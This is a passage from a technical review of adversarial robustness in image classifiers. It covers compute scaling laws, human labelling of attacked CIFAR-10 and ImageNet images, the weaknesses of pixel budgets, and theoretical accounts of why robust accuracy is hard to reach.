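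The formula also implies that each tenfold increase in compute removes about 24% of the loss that compute can still reduce, if the compute is divided optimally between network size and images. The predictions below are for accuracy under the PGD attack.

| Training FLOPs | With the best current images (FID 1.65) | With perfect images (FID 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | 73% | 78% |
| 10²² | 76% | 81% |
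| 10²³ | 78% | 83% |
| 10²⁵ | 80% | 86% |
| 10³⁰ | 83% | 89% |
| Unlimited | 84% | 90% |

With images from current generators, the first tenfold increase in training compute adds about 2.4 points, and each later one adds less. At 10²¹ FLOPs, perfect images would add more than four points with no extra training compute, so a better generator could now improve accuracy more than a tenfold increase in compute would.

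Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ FLOPs, even with unlimited perfect data. That is about 700 million times the compute of the record model, and 25,000 high-end GPUs would need some 3,000 years to do it. In the team's small study, people averaged an estimated 90.46%, slightly above the formula's limit of 89.8%, so "human performance" here must mean about 90%.

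This estimate extrapolates across almost nine orders of magnitude from experiments that stop at about 10²¹ FLOPs, so its exact value means little. The limit is uncertain too. A second formula, which models the effect of poor images differently, gives a loss floor of 0.52 for perfect data instead of 0.48, and the same conversion to accuracy would then give a limit of about 87%. The relation between loss and accuracy may also not stay linear outside the range of the experiments. The prediction for the next factor of ten in compute is much more reliable, and the predicted gain would still be small if the limit were several points higher.

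Pan, Tang and colleagues, in *Rethinking RobustBench*, identify the close similarity between images in large synthetic training sets and the benchmark's test images as a possible source of inflated robustness scores. If the effect is large, some of the gain from more synthetic data comes from training on more images that resemble CIFAR-10's test images, and that part would not carry over to other photographs.

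### Trying to avoid the cost

Bartoldson and colleagues conclude that the field needs more efficient training methods and better network designs. One obvious way to reduce compute is to use a weaker attack during training. With one attack step instead of ten, each of their training steps would take the compute of nine forward passes instead of 27. But their curve is so flat that, even if the weaker attack did no harm, using the threefold reduction to fund a larger run would add only about 1.2 points.

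*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (Habibi, Ziu and colleagues, 2026) reports a far larger reduction in training compute, using no adversarial training. Its network consists of artificial oscillators, units that rotate and pull their neighbours towards a common direction. The network first learns to predict one altered view of an image from another, then trains on labelled images in the ordinary way. Training took 3.99 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs, 358 times less than the record model, and the reported robust accuracy is 76.63%.

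That score is not comparable with 73.71%. The network starts its oscillators in random states, so Habibi and colleagues used a version of AutoAttack for randomized models, which contains two attacks instead of four. Adversarial examples they made on a different network, a ResNet-50, reduced accuracy to 70.59%. Because that attack used no information about the oscillator network, its success suggests the white-box attack was not working properly.

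The method is also very sensitive to its settings. When each oscillator moved in four dimensions instead of two, clean accuracy rose from 86.81% to 92.06%, but robust accuracy fell from 76.63% to 0.03%. Habibi and colleagues acknowledge that stronger adaptive attacks may lower their robust accuracy further. Until outside researchers try such attacks, the result is weak evidence that robustness can be achieved with this little compute.

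### How AdvXL trained on a billion images

AdvXL set the ImageNet record with adversarial training that used little compute per picture for most of the run. Wang split the run into a long stage on small pictures with a weak attack and a short stage on full-size pictures with a stronger one. In the first stage, the largest model processed 5.12 billion pictures of 84 by 84 pixels with a two-step attack. It then processed 38.4 million pictures at the usual 224 by 224 pixels and 6.4 million at 336 by 336, with a three-step attack.

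Small pictures save so much compute because the amount a vision transformer needs depends on the number of patches. This model's patches are 14 pixels wide, so an 84-pixel picture has 36 of them and a 224-pixel picture has 256. The first stage therefore uses about a seventh as much compute per picture as it would at full size.

In tests on a smaller transformer, shrinking the first-stage images to 112 pixels cut that stage's computation to a quarter and lowered robust accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack from 54.5% to 52.5%. Hiding three quarters of the patches at random saved as much computation but lowered accuracy to 46.5%. Using one attack step instead of three in the first stage did not change the final score. Without the second stage, the model reached only 39.3%.

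Most pictures on the web have captions instead of class labels, so Wang trained the image network to match each attacked picture with its caption. A separate text network with fixed weights converted the captions into vectors.

The final model had five times as many parameters as the previous largest and trained on about 1,000 times as much data. Robust accuracy rose from 59.6% to 71.0%, and clean accuracy rose from 78.9% to 83.9%. Training took about 15 times as much compute as the previous best model, and would have taken more than 300 times as much without the shortcuts.

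Wang gives the total as 6.3 × 10²⁰ operations, but this figure appears to leave out the backward passes and to count each multiplication and its addition as one operation. Counted the same way as the CIFAR-10 record, the total is roughly 3 × 10²¹. The ImageNet record therefore used only about twice as much compute as the CIFAR-10 one, even though ImageNet's images are far larger.

Smaller runs show what contributed to the gain. ViT-B, ViT-L and ViT-H are vision transformers of increasing size. The compute figures use Wang's own count, and robust accuracy is accuracy under the 20-step PGD attack.

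| Network | Pictures added to ImageNet | Compute (10¹⁹) | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | none | 0.5 | 73.4% | 53.0% |
| ViT-L | none | 1.7 | 75.0% | 55.0% |
| ViT-H | none | 5.7 | 76.7% | 54.8% |
| ViT-L | about 13 million | 1.7 | 75.8% | 56.1% |
| ViT-L | about 13 million, longer training | 3.4 | 77.2% | 58.3% |
| ViT-H | about 13 million, longer training | 6.3 | 79.0% | 60.5% |
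| ViT-L | 400 million | 8.8 | 80.5% | 62.2% |
| ViT-H | about 1.3 billion | 26.6 | 83.3% | 68.2% |

With training on ImageNet alone, moving from ViT-L to ViT-H more than tripled compute and did not improve robust accuracy. With 13 million more images, ViT-H scored 2.2 points higher than ViT-L in robust accuracy. This agrees with the CIFAR-10 finding that network size and data have to grow together. More varied images alone raised ViT-L's robust accuracy by 1.1 points with no increase in compute.

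Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data*, then reached 71.54% robust accuracy on ImageNet with synthetic images and larger models. Earlier attempts to use synthetic images on ImageNet had brought limited gains. The loss swung up and down during training, which led to overfitting, and they changed the training procedure to reduce this. Their score is only half a point above AdvXL's, a difference that could be due to chance on a test of 5,000 images. More usefully, they found that synthetic images can support the same level of robust accuracy as a billion web pictures.

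Web-scale adversarial training also helps models that answer questions about images. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) compared three related models under attack on four tests of captioning and question answering. The ordinary model averaged 1.0, one whose image network had brief adversarial training averaged 20.1, and one trained adversarially on web-scale data and then on instructions averaged 61.5.

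A team that includes Bartoldson also tested whether models could gain robustness from extra compute when answering, instead of during training. One simple method was to repeat an instruction on how to handle conflicting evidence. Extra compute helped the most robust model considerably but did little for models without initial robustness, so it supplements adversarial training more than it replaces it. The team still describes the scaling of existing adversarial training as highly inefficient.

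### Comparison with ordinary image training

Ordinary image classifiers also approach a limit as compute grows. Zhai, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Vision Transformers*, trained models with 5 million to 2 billion parameters on 1 million to 3 billion pictures. They describe the lowest error for a given amount of compute C as

$$\text{error} = a\,(C+d)^{-b} + c$$

The constant c is the error that would remain with unlimited compute, and d accounts for the answers that even a trivial model gets right. Between these extremes, error followed a power law over more than two orders of magnitude of compute. Increasing the data from one billion to three billion images still improved the largest models but not the small ones. The best model reached 90.45% clean accuracy on ImageNet, and Zhai and colleagues already saw signs that accuracy on the benchmark was nearing its ceiling.

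Like Bartoldson and colleagues' formula, this has a part that compute reduces and a part that it does not. Debenedetti and colleagues wrote that ordinary training benefits much more from compute than adversarial training does. But their law describes accuracy, whereas scaling laws for ordinary training usually describe error or loss, so the exponents are not directly comparable. Their exponent means that for a model with 60% robust accuracy, ten times the compute cuts robust error by only about 3.5%.

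AdvXL allows a fairer comparison because each run has both a clean and a robust score. The run in the table with the most compute used about 53 times as much as the run with the least. Between them, clean error fell from 26.6% to 16.7% and robust error from 47.0% to 31.8%, which are relative reductions of about 24% and 20% for each tenfold increase in compute. Robust error on ImageNet therefore fell almost as fast, proportionally, as clean error, although each model still made nearly twice as many errors under attack as on clean images.

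### Whether ImageNet contradicts the CIFAR-10 results

The ImageNet results contradict the exponent of 0.01 as a general law. Over the same 53-fold range, each tenfold increase in compute multiplied robust accuracy by about 1.16, rather than the 1.02 that exponent implies. CIFAR-10 results had already contradicted the law by 2024. From the 59.92% run to the 73.71% record, accuracy rose by about nine points per tenfold increase in compute, nearly the same as in AdvXL's runs. Measured from the published 63.58% instead, the rise is still between six and seven points. In both cases the data improved along with the compute, so the gains can't be credited to compute alone.

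The conflict with Bartoldson and colleagues' formula is much weaker. Their curve is flat because CIFAR-10 models have already achieved most of the gain from extra data. The earlier ImageNet models that Wang compares with AdvXL were all adversarially trained on ImageNet's own 1.28 million images, so adding a billion more produced a gain that CIFAR-10 models had already made over several years. The ImageNet test also uses half the perturbation budget, so the maximum achievable robust accuracy may be higher.

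Each tenfold increase in compute removes about 24% of the reducible loss on CIFAR-10, close to the 20% reduction in total robust error on ImageNet. Progress on the two benchmarks looks more different than it is because most of the remaining CIFAR-10 loss is a floor that more compute can't lower. AdvXL's results look like the early part of a similar curve, still well above its floor, and Wang saw no sign of saturation even after 5.12 billion training images.

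Nobody has published a fitted limit for robust accuracy on ImageNet, so we don't know how high it can go. The rise from 71.0% to 71.54% a year later could be an early sign of flattening, but two models with different training data are too few to show a trend. Using 15 times as much compute added 11.4 points on ImageNet. The same increase over the current CIFAR-10 record would add only about 2.7 points, according to the formula.

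## Human performance on attacked images and the ceiling of the test

A robust accuracy of 100% is a sensible goal only if no allowed alteration changes what a picture shows, but some alterations within the CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 do. In one example from Bartoldson and colleagues, a horse looks like a dog after AutoAttack has altered the picture. The only answer scored as correct is still "horse", so a classifier that labeled the picture as people see it would be marked wrong. Such a picture is an invalid image, meaning one that no longer visibly shows the object named by its label.

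### A human test on the record model's failures

To find out how common such images are, Bartoldson and colleagues examined the test images that their own record model misclassified under AutoAttack. The model labelled 7,371 of the 10,000 images correctly and failed on 2,629. Three members of the research team labelled the attacked version of every failure in a web application, in batches of 100, choosing one of the ten classes for each image and marking their confidence as low or high. They also labelled the original versions. GPT-4 labelled the attacked versions as a fourth rater.

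The three people got an average of about 1,675 attacked pictures right (64%), and GPT-4 got 1,160 right (44%). To estimate a score for the whole test, the team assumed that people would also have labelled correctly every picture that the model got right:

$$\frac{7371 + 1675}{10000} \approx 90.46\%$$

The same calculation gives GPT-4 85.31%. The human figure is close to the limit of the team's scaling law.

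Because one rater can misjudge a valid picture or guess correctly by luck, the team counted a picture as valid if at least two of the four raters named the correct class, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 1,902 pictures were valid and 727 were invalid. About 280 of the invalid pictures (39%) were "deceptive", meaning that most of the raters made the same mistake as the network. The rest were "ambiguous", with no clear object.

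Removing the invalid pictures leaves 9,273 and raises both scores.

| | All 10,000 pictures | Without the 727 invalid ones |
|---|---|---|
| Record model | 7,371 right, or 73.71% | 7,371 right, or 79.49% |
| Average person (estimated) | 9,046 right, or 90.46% | about 8,945 right, or 96.46% |

When the team removed the invalid pictures, the model lost no correct answers because it had misclassified all of those pictures. People lost about 100 correct answers because they had been right on about 14% of them, not much better than the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes.

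### What the 90% figure measures

Three raters are too few to show how much people differ, and these three were not independent of the research. They knew CIFAR-10 well and knew they were looking at attacked pictures. The team acknowledges the small sample and has put some of the pictures in a public online quiz.

The estimate is too high because it assumes people would make no mistakes on the other 7,371 pictures. If they mislabelled 2% of those, the estimate would fall to about 89%.

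The attack also did not cause all of the human errors. People's accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked pictures than on the originals, so it was 85% to 89% on the originals, depending on whether the drop is relative or in percentage points. At that rate, they would have missed about 300 to 400 of these pictures without any attack, which accounts for three or four of the 9.5 points between their estimated score and 100%.

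The model's clean accuracy of 93.68% helps to explain this, because it means the model had already misclassified 632 of the 2,629 pictures before the attack. AutoAttack normally leaves such pictures unaltered, so almost a quarter of the "attacked" set probably consisted of difficult originals. Some of the 727 invalid pictures may have been unclear or mislabeled from the start.

Bartoldson and colleagues note in a footnote that the 90.46% figure measures how often the correct class is still visible, not how robust people are. AutoAttack searched for changes that would fool this particular network and stopped working on a picture once it had succeeded. An attack designed to fool people would presumably succeed on more pictures. GPT-4's 85.31% likewise does not show that it is more robust than the record model, since the attack never targeted GPT-4.

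The revised score of 79.49% is also biased, because the team looked for invalid pictures only among the model's failures, and removing those could only raise its score. An attack on a different network would alter the same photographs differently and make a different set invalid, so a fair version of the revised test would need people to check the attacked pictures for every new model.

The study gives a rough ceiling. If its ratings are right, a classifier that agreed with people on every picture could score at most 92.73%, because AutoAttack found an allowed version of each of the other 727 pictures that people could not label correctly. A sharper observer might still make out the ambiguous pictures. Counting only the deceptive ones raises the ceiling to about 97%. Both figures could fall if someone searched directly for changes that alter what people see.

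### How a model can score above the ceiling

A classifier can score above this ceiling by keeping the original label after the object has changed. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, showed that some robust models do this on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They took an image of a digit, found the most similar training image of a different digit after small shifts and rotations, and altered the first to resemble the second as closely as the perturbation limit allowed. They also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the limit.

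Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a digit other than the original.

| Pictures | Budget (pixel values from 0 to 1) | Alterations that changed the digit for people |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | none | 0% |
| Altered by program | 0.3 | 21% |
| Altered by hand | 0.3 | 26% |
| Altered by program | 0.4 | 37% |
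| Altered by hand | 0.4 | 88% |

One tested model had a certified accuracy of 87% at a budget of 0.4. The proof was correct, but it guaranteed the original label even where the alteration made people see another digit. On the hand-altered pictures, the model agreed with people only 12% of the time. Adversarial training had a similar effect. On the program's successful alterations at 0.3, an ordinary network gave the new, correct digit 33% of the time, and a network adversarially trained at that budget never did.

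These budgets are far larger than the standard 8/255 for CIFAR-10. A budget of 0.4, for example, is 102/255. Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST because it was the only image task on which models were already strongly robust, and they expected the problem to appear elsewhere as robustness improved. They cite earlier work in which changes of 25/255 reliably fooled people on CIFAR-10. The deceptive images from Bartoldson and colleagues suggest that by 2024 the problem had appeared at 8/255.

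### When attacked pictures mislead people

Attacks on ordinary networks have only a weak effect on people. For *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues added a layer that imitated the blurring in the human eye to each of ten networks, then altered ImageNet pictures by 32/255 to fool all ten at once. They showed 38 people each picture for about 65 milliseconds and asked them to choose between two classes, such as cat and dog.

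People made more mistakes on the attacked images than on control images, in which the same alteration was upside down. The upside-down alteration distorts an image just as much but hardly affects the networks. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, put the increase at 4 to 9 percentage points in an experiment of the same design and size.

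Elsayed and colleagues concluded that they had fooled people rather than changed the true class, because the original class was generally still clear to anyone with time to look. In an untimed version with cats and dogs, Veerabadran and colleagues measured an error rate of 13.5%, against 8.9% for the control. They think part of the effect may come from the alteration hiding useful details.

Veerabadran and colleagues used a more sensitive test at smaller budgets, from 2/255 to 16/255. People viewed two altered versions of one picture for as long as they liked and chose the one that looked more like a given class, such as a cat. They chose the version that the networks scored higher for that class about four to six percentage points more often than chance. The alterations therefore carry some information that people can use, but an effect this small would rarely make a picture invalid.

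Attacks on adversarially trained networks affect people far more than attacks on ordinary networks. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) altered animal pictures using either an ordinary ResNet-50 or adversarially trained versions of it. People saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and chose among nine categories. With alterations from one of the adversarially trained networks and an l2 budget of 30, about 90% of their answers did not match the original animal. When the attack aimed for a particular animal, people chose it about 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Alterations of the same size from the ordinary network had almost no effect.

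Longer viewing, up to 800 milliseconds, made little difference. People were still more robust than the networks, and alterations typically had to be about twice as large for people to make as many mistakes.

An l2 budget of 30 is about five times the largest l2 change that the standard ImageNet budget of 4/255 permits, so these results do not show how many images become invalid in the usual test. They do suggest why invalid images are a recent problem. An attack can fool an ordinary network with patterns that mean nothing to people, but a robust network ignores many of those patterns, so the attack has to change shapes and textures that people also rely on. As models improve, a larger share of their remaining errors is likely to be on invalid images.

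Experiments of this kind can exaggerate how much people and networks agree. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers found in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020) that agreement on several kinds of adversarial images was weak and depended on which pictures and answer options the experimenters chose. People seemed to guess from features such as colour, and agreement fell almost to chance once the experiments controlled for this. Such guesses don't easily explain the effect that Gaziv and colleagues found, because people could choose any of nine animals and usually chose the intended one.

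### Why a pixel budget is a poor measure of visible change

The l-infinity budget does not restrict the pattern that changes to different pixels form. Random changes of 8/255 look like faint grain, but changes of the same size can add or hide an outline by darkening one side of an edge and brightening the other along its whole length. Elsayed and colleagues noticed that their attack strengthened and disrupted edges, altered textures and used dark areas, where a small change in value can be easier to see.

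A limit on the total change to an image also fails to distinguish changes that mislead people from changes that don't. Gaziv and colleagues estimate that people's answers are robust to random changes with an l2 norm of up to 30, but targeted changes with a norm of 30 misled people most of the time. In an example from Tramèr and colleagues, a change with an l2 norm of 19 replaces a goldfinch with a pineapple, while random noise of the same size is imperceptible.

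A budget also excludes many changes that people would ignore. Moving a photograph one pixel to the left can change pixel values along a sharp edge by far more than 8/255, and so can brightening it slightly.

The l-infinity norm became the usual choice partly because other norms worked less well on simple images. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, found that under other common norms, some pairs of different MNIST digits are closer together than a digit and a noisy copy of itself. One 7 and one 9 are 3.21 apart in l2 norm, while changing all 784 pixels of a digit by 0.3 moves it 8.4. In l-infinity norm the same 7 and 9 are 0.996 apart, almost the maximum, because at least one pixel is nearly black in one and nearly white in the other.

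No simple formula is likely to solve the problem. Tramèr and colleagues prove that a distance measure that always placed pictures of the same class closer together than pictures of different classes would be as hard to build as a perfect classifier. Anyone with such a measure could label a new picture by finding the nearest labelled one.

Without a pixel budget, an attacker may change the picture in obvious ways. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) tested six attacks of this kind, three that change colours and three that use diffusion models. Across 346 participants, people could tell that pictures from all six had been altered. GPT-4o consistently flagged pictures from four of the attacks but would have missed the other two, so a model can do only some of the first screening. A picture can still be valid after a visible change, since a recoloured picture of a dog should still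 be labelled "dog". A good test therefore has to check separately whether people notice a change and whether the change alters the correct label.

### How much of the gap remains

The record model's score is 26.29 points short of 100%. Bartoldson and colleagues' ratings divide that gap into three parts.

| Pictures the record model got wrong | Number | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid | 727 | 7.3 |
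| Valid, but missed by the average person | about 328 | 3.3 |
| Valid, and labelled correctly by the average person | about 1,574 | 15.7 |

Invalid images account for about 28% of the gap, or less if some of them were unclear before the attack. About 60% of the gap comes from images that an average person still labels correctly. The ceiling also can't explain why progress on CIFAR-10 has slowed since 2024, because the record is still 19 points below the ceiling.

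Bartoldson and colleagues give no comparable figure for ImageNet, where the single label per picture adds another complication. In *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy* (2017), an attack cut an ordinary network's accuracy from 77.31% to 7.96%. The researchers then showed the attacked pictures to paid workers. For 22% of the attacked pictures, at least four out of five workers accepted the network's new answer, which often named something else visible in the picture.

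Robust ImageNet models still differ from people in ways that these flaws do not explain. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures, each of which made two of four robust models confidently disagree. Sixty people then chose between the two models' answers. Each of the four models agreed with people about half the time. The average had to be 50% because every choice matched exactly one of the two models, but no model did much better than the others.

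Seventeen other RobustBench models, which were not used to make the pictures, give a fairer comparison. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Among these 17, models with higher robust accuracy did not agree more closely with people, so a higher leaderboard score need not mean that a model classifies images more as people do. The pictures were not small alterations of photographs, so the result does not measure errors within the pixel budget.

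Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, compared networks with people, using real photographs as a stand-in for human judgment. They started from random noise and adjusted it until a network was more than 90% confident that it showed, for example, a cat. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the resulting pictures varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible independent directions, compared with 10 to 20 for real photographs of one class. Across 18 networks, the pictures varied in fewer directions when the network was more robust, but even the most robust network accepted a far wider range of pictures than the photographs cover. The stand-in is imperfect because people also recognise cats in drawings and noisy pictures, but few people would see a cat in the near-random patterns that some of these networks accept.

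## Theories of why robust accuracy is harder to reach

People correctly label nearly two thirds of the attacked CIFAR-10 images that the record model gets wrong, so most of those images still contain enough information for the right answer. Theorists disagree about why networks fail to use it. Some blame the data, either because the features that give high clean accuracy are easy to reverse or because there are too few training images. Others blame the networks' size or the training method. Each explanation implies a different way to raise robust accuracy, so results since 2017 partly test them.

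### Weak features that an attacker can reverse

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a simple task in which no classifier can have both very high clean accuracy and high robust accuracy. Each example belongs to class +1 or class −1. It has one strong feature, which equals the class with probability p and has the opposite sign otherwise. It also has many weak features, each a random number with variance 1 and a mean of η for class +1 or −η for class −1, where η is small.

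Suppose p is 95% and there are 100 weak features with η = 0.3. One weak feature has the right sign only about 62% of the time. The average of all 100 has a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.1, so it has the right sign 99.9% of the time. But an attacker who can shift every feature by 0.6 can move that mean to −0.3, and the average then has the right sign only 0.1% of the time. The strong feature is always 1 or −1, so a shift of 0.6 can't change its sign.

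| Features the classifier uses | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (budget 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the 100 weak ones | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| The strong one only | 95% | 95% |

Combining the two kinds of feature does not avoid the problem. Once the attacker has reversed the weak features, an example whose strong feature is right looks exactly like an unaltered example of the other class whose strong feature is wrong. The classifier has to give both the same answer. Out of every 100 unaltered examples, five have a wrong strong feature, and a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can miss at most one of those five. Under attack it can therefore be right on at most a fifth of the other 95, or 19%. The general theorem is

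$$\text{robust accuracy} \le \frac{p}{1-p}\,(1-\text{clean accuracy})$$

for any budget of at least 2η. With p at 95%, a clean accuracy of 96% allows at most 76% robust accuracy. The limit comes from the task itself, so more training data would not remove it.

Tsipras and colleagues found a similar pattern in MNIST's handwritten digits. An ordinary linear classifier gave some weight to pixels only weakly related to the label, while an adversarially trained one ignored them. When they trained ordinary classifiers on progressively more pixels, adding the most informative first, clean accuracy rose and robustness fell.

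One objection to this theory is that people are both accurate and robust. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people score below networks on some benchmarks, perhaps because people ignore the fragile features. Ignoring fragile features could explain some of the clean accuracy that defended models lose, which Bunzel put at 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 for similar networks. It explains low robust accuracy less well, because the classifier that uses only the strong feature scores the same with and without an attack, whereas the record CIFAR-10 model drops from 93.68% to 73.71% under attack.

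### Too few training images

A robust classifier may also exist but take far more examples to find. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018), each of two classes is a cloud of points around its own centre, and the centres are opposite each other. The noise is low enough that a single training example gives 99% clean accuracy. For an input of d numbers and a budget ε, the number of examples n needed for high robust accuracy satisfies

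$$\frac{c}{\log d} \le \frac{n}{\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}} \le c'$$

where c and c′ are constants. With fewer examples than the lower limit, no learning method can do much better than guessing.

A linear classifier, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results, shows why robust accuracy can require more training data than clean accuracy. Weights learned from one noisy example are mostly noise, but their errors largely cancel out on an unaltered test example. An attacker who knows the weights can push every input value in the harmful direction, so that the errors add up. Averaging more training examples makes the weights less noisy, which reduces the effect of the attack.

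For example, suppose each input has 10,000 values, the class centres have values of 1 or −1, the noise has a standard deviation of 5, and the budget is 0.5. Using the average of the training examples as the weights gives approximately these scores:

| Training examples | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | over 99.9% | 0% |
| 4 | over 99.9% | 30% |
| 9 | over 99.9% | 99% |

The same difference appeared on real images. On CIFAR-10, Schmidt and colleagues trained a network that correctly classified nearly all attacked training images and about 87% of clean test images, but only 47% of attacked test images. On SVHN, a set of over 600,000 photographed house-number digits, clean accuracy levelled off with far fewer training images than robust accuracy did.

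Whether robustness requires more data depends on the kind of image. In a second model, every input value is either 1 or −1. Rounding an attacked value restores the original, so one example is again enough. Rounding helped on MNIST, where most pixels are nearly black or white, but made no difference on CIFAR-10.

This theory correctly predicted that extra photographs would help. In 2020, they raised the robust accuracy of a WideResNet-70-16 from 57.14% to 65.87%. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (Zhai, Cai and colleagues, 2019) explained that extra photographs need no human labels because, as with the TRADES loss, training can make a model's answers more stable under attack without using the correct answers.

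Synthetic images fit the theory less well. The lower limit applies to every method that starts from the same n examples, even one that first trains an image generator on them. The generators behind the CIFAR-10 records learned only from the original 50,000 images, yet their output raised the same type of network to 70.69% robust accuracy. The original images must therefore have contained enough information for at least that score, and earlier training methods failed to extract it. Schmidt and colleagues had suggested that CIFAR-10 might be too small to train a standard convolutional network robustly, when the best published result was 47%.

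### Smoothness and the number of parameters

A robust network has to be smooth, which means that its Lipschitz constant, the limit on how far it can magnify a change in the picture, has to be small. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that a function with p parameters that closely fits n noisy training examples, each made of d numbers, must have a Lipschitz constant of at least roughly

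$$\mathrm{Lip}(f) \gtrsim \sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

The exact bound has logarithmic factors and a factor for how closely the function fits the noise. Fitting n examples takes about n parameters, or 50,000 for CIFAR-10, but fitting them smoothly takes about n × d, or about 154 million.

The proof starts with a single function with Lipschitz constant L, chosen before anyone sees the data. Under the theorem's main assumption, isoperimetry, a smooth function of a high-dimensional input gives almost the same output for most inputs, so it is unlikely to match varied labels. The probability that it fits all n examples is at most about exp(−nd/L²). A network with p parameters can represent roughly exp(p) meaningfully different functions. For one of them to have a fair chance of fitting, p must be at least about nd/L², which rearranges to the bound above.

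The theorem also assumes that the labels contain some randomness and that the network fits part of it. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (Peter, 2026) relaxes the isoperimetry assumption and extends the law to functions with several outputs and to training examples that depend on one another. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (Shmalo, 2026) proves the original conjecture for a large family of two-layer networks, up to a logarithmic factor. *The Price of Robustness* (Von Berg et al., 2026) derives a version for classifiers, which output a class instead of a continuous number.

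Bubeck and Sellke compared their law with Mądry and colleagues' MNIST experiments. In those experiments, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at about three million. The law suggests that a robust model needs between one and ten million parameters if MNIST images have only 15 to 150 effective dimensions. For ImageNet, they estimated that good robust models would need at least 10 to 100 billion parameters, while the robust models of the time had 0.1 to 1 billion. They called this discussion "highly speculative".

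The ImageNet estimate depends heavily on two assumptions, 14 million images and an effective dimension of around 2,000. The benchmark has only 1.28 million training images, and using that number lowers the estimate to about 2.6 billion parameters. Bubeck and Sellke also cite a measurement that puts ImageNet's effective dimension at about 40. Using both figures, 50 million parameters would be enough. The range from 50 million to 100 billion is too wide for the recorded results to confirm or refute.

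CIFAR-10 gives a clearer test of whether having enough parameters makes a model robust. WideResNet-70-16 has 267 million parameters, more than n × d for the original images even if every pixel value counts as a separate dimension, but it reached only 57.14% robust accuracy without added images. This does not contradict the theorem, which sets a minimum number of parameters but does not guarantee robustness above it. Peter cites work by Bombari and colleagues in which one type of model stays fragile however large it becomes.

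The law also does not apply if training ends before the network fits the noise in the labels. Bubeck and Sellke link this to Rice, Wong and Kolter's finding that early stopping greatly improves robust accuracy. This exception may also explain how AdvXL reached 71.0% on ImageNet with about as many training images as parameters, since it trained on each image only a few times and had little chance to memorise it.

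The results support the idea that network size and data have to grow together. Larger networks improved robust accuracy most when they were trained on extra images, and under the formula that Bartoldson and colleagues fitted, both should increase at about the same rate. But language models follow a similar rule with no attacker involved, so this is only weak evidence for a law specific to robustness.

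### How far apart the classes are

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argued that real images do not force a trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. Leaving out a few duplicated or very noisy images, they found the nearest training image with a different label for each image, measuring distance by the largest change to any pixel value.

| Dataset | Usual budget | Smallest distance between training images, in budgets | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image, in budgets |
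|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 7.4 | 8.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 6.8 | 7.1 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 36 | 45 |

The closest CIFAR-10 training images from different classes differ by 0.212 on a scale from 0 to 1, almost seven times the attack budget. If all possible images of different classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier that gives each image the label of the nearest class is perfectly robust to changes smaller than r. The altered image is still within r of its own class and more than r from every other class, so its label can't change.

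The classifier in Yang and colleagues' theorem needs to know every image a class could contain. If it has only the training images to compare against, it becomes an ordinary nearest-neighbour method and is no longer guaranteed to be robust and accurate. Yang and colleagues accept that the theorem shows only that a robust and accurate classifier exists, and that finding one is a separate problem.

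The measurement by Yang and colleagues also does not rule out the kind of trade-off that Tsipras and colleagues described. In the Tsipras task with 100 weak features, any two data points almost always differ by a large random amount in at least one feature. A sample of 50,000 would almost certainly show the classes more than two budgets apart, so it would pass the separation test even though the trade-off provably exists. Yang and colleagues object that the classes in that task do overlap, because the random features can take any value. A finite sample cannot show whether classes of photographs overlap in the same way.

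The attacked images that misled both the record model and most human raters show that an image that looks like a dog can be within 8/255 of a photograph of a horse. The sets of all pictures that people would call dogs and horses are therefore not well separated, even though the photographs in the dataset are.

Yang and colleagues attribute the gap between theory and practice to the poor generalisation of robust training. With a fairly small network and the TRADES loss, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was about 91% on the training images and 48.6% on the test images. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, lowered robust accuracy on the training images to about 79% and raised it on the test images to 52.3%. Clean accuracy also rose slightly, from 84.5% to 84.7%.

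### When correct training data lowers clean accuracy

Extra training examples can lower clean accuracy when data are scarce, even if they are labelled correctly. In *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues show this with a three-weight model. The true weights are (1, 0, 1), and the only training input is (0, 0, 1), whose correct output is 1. Many sets of weights fit this example. A common rule is to choose the smallest, (0, 0, 1), which is wrong only in the first weight.

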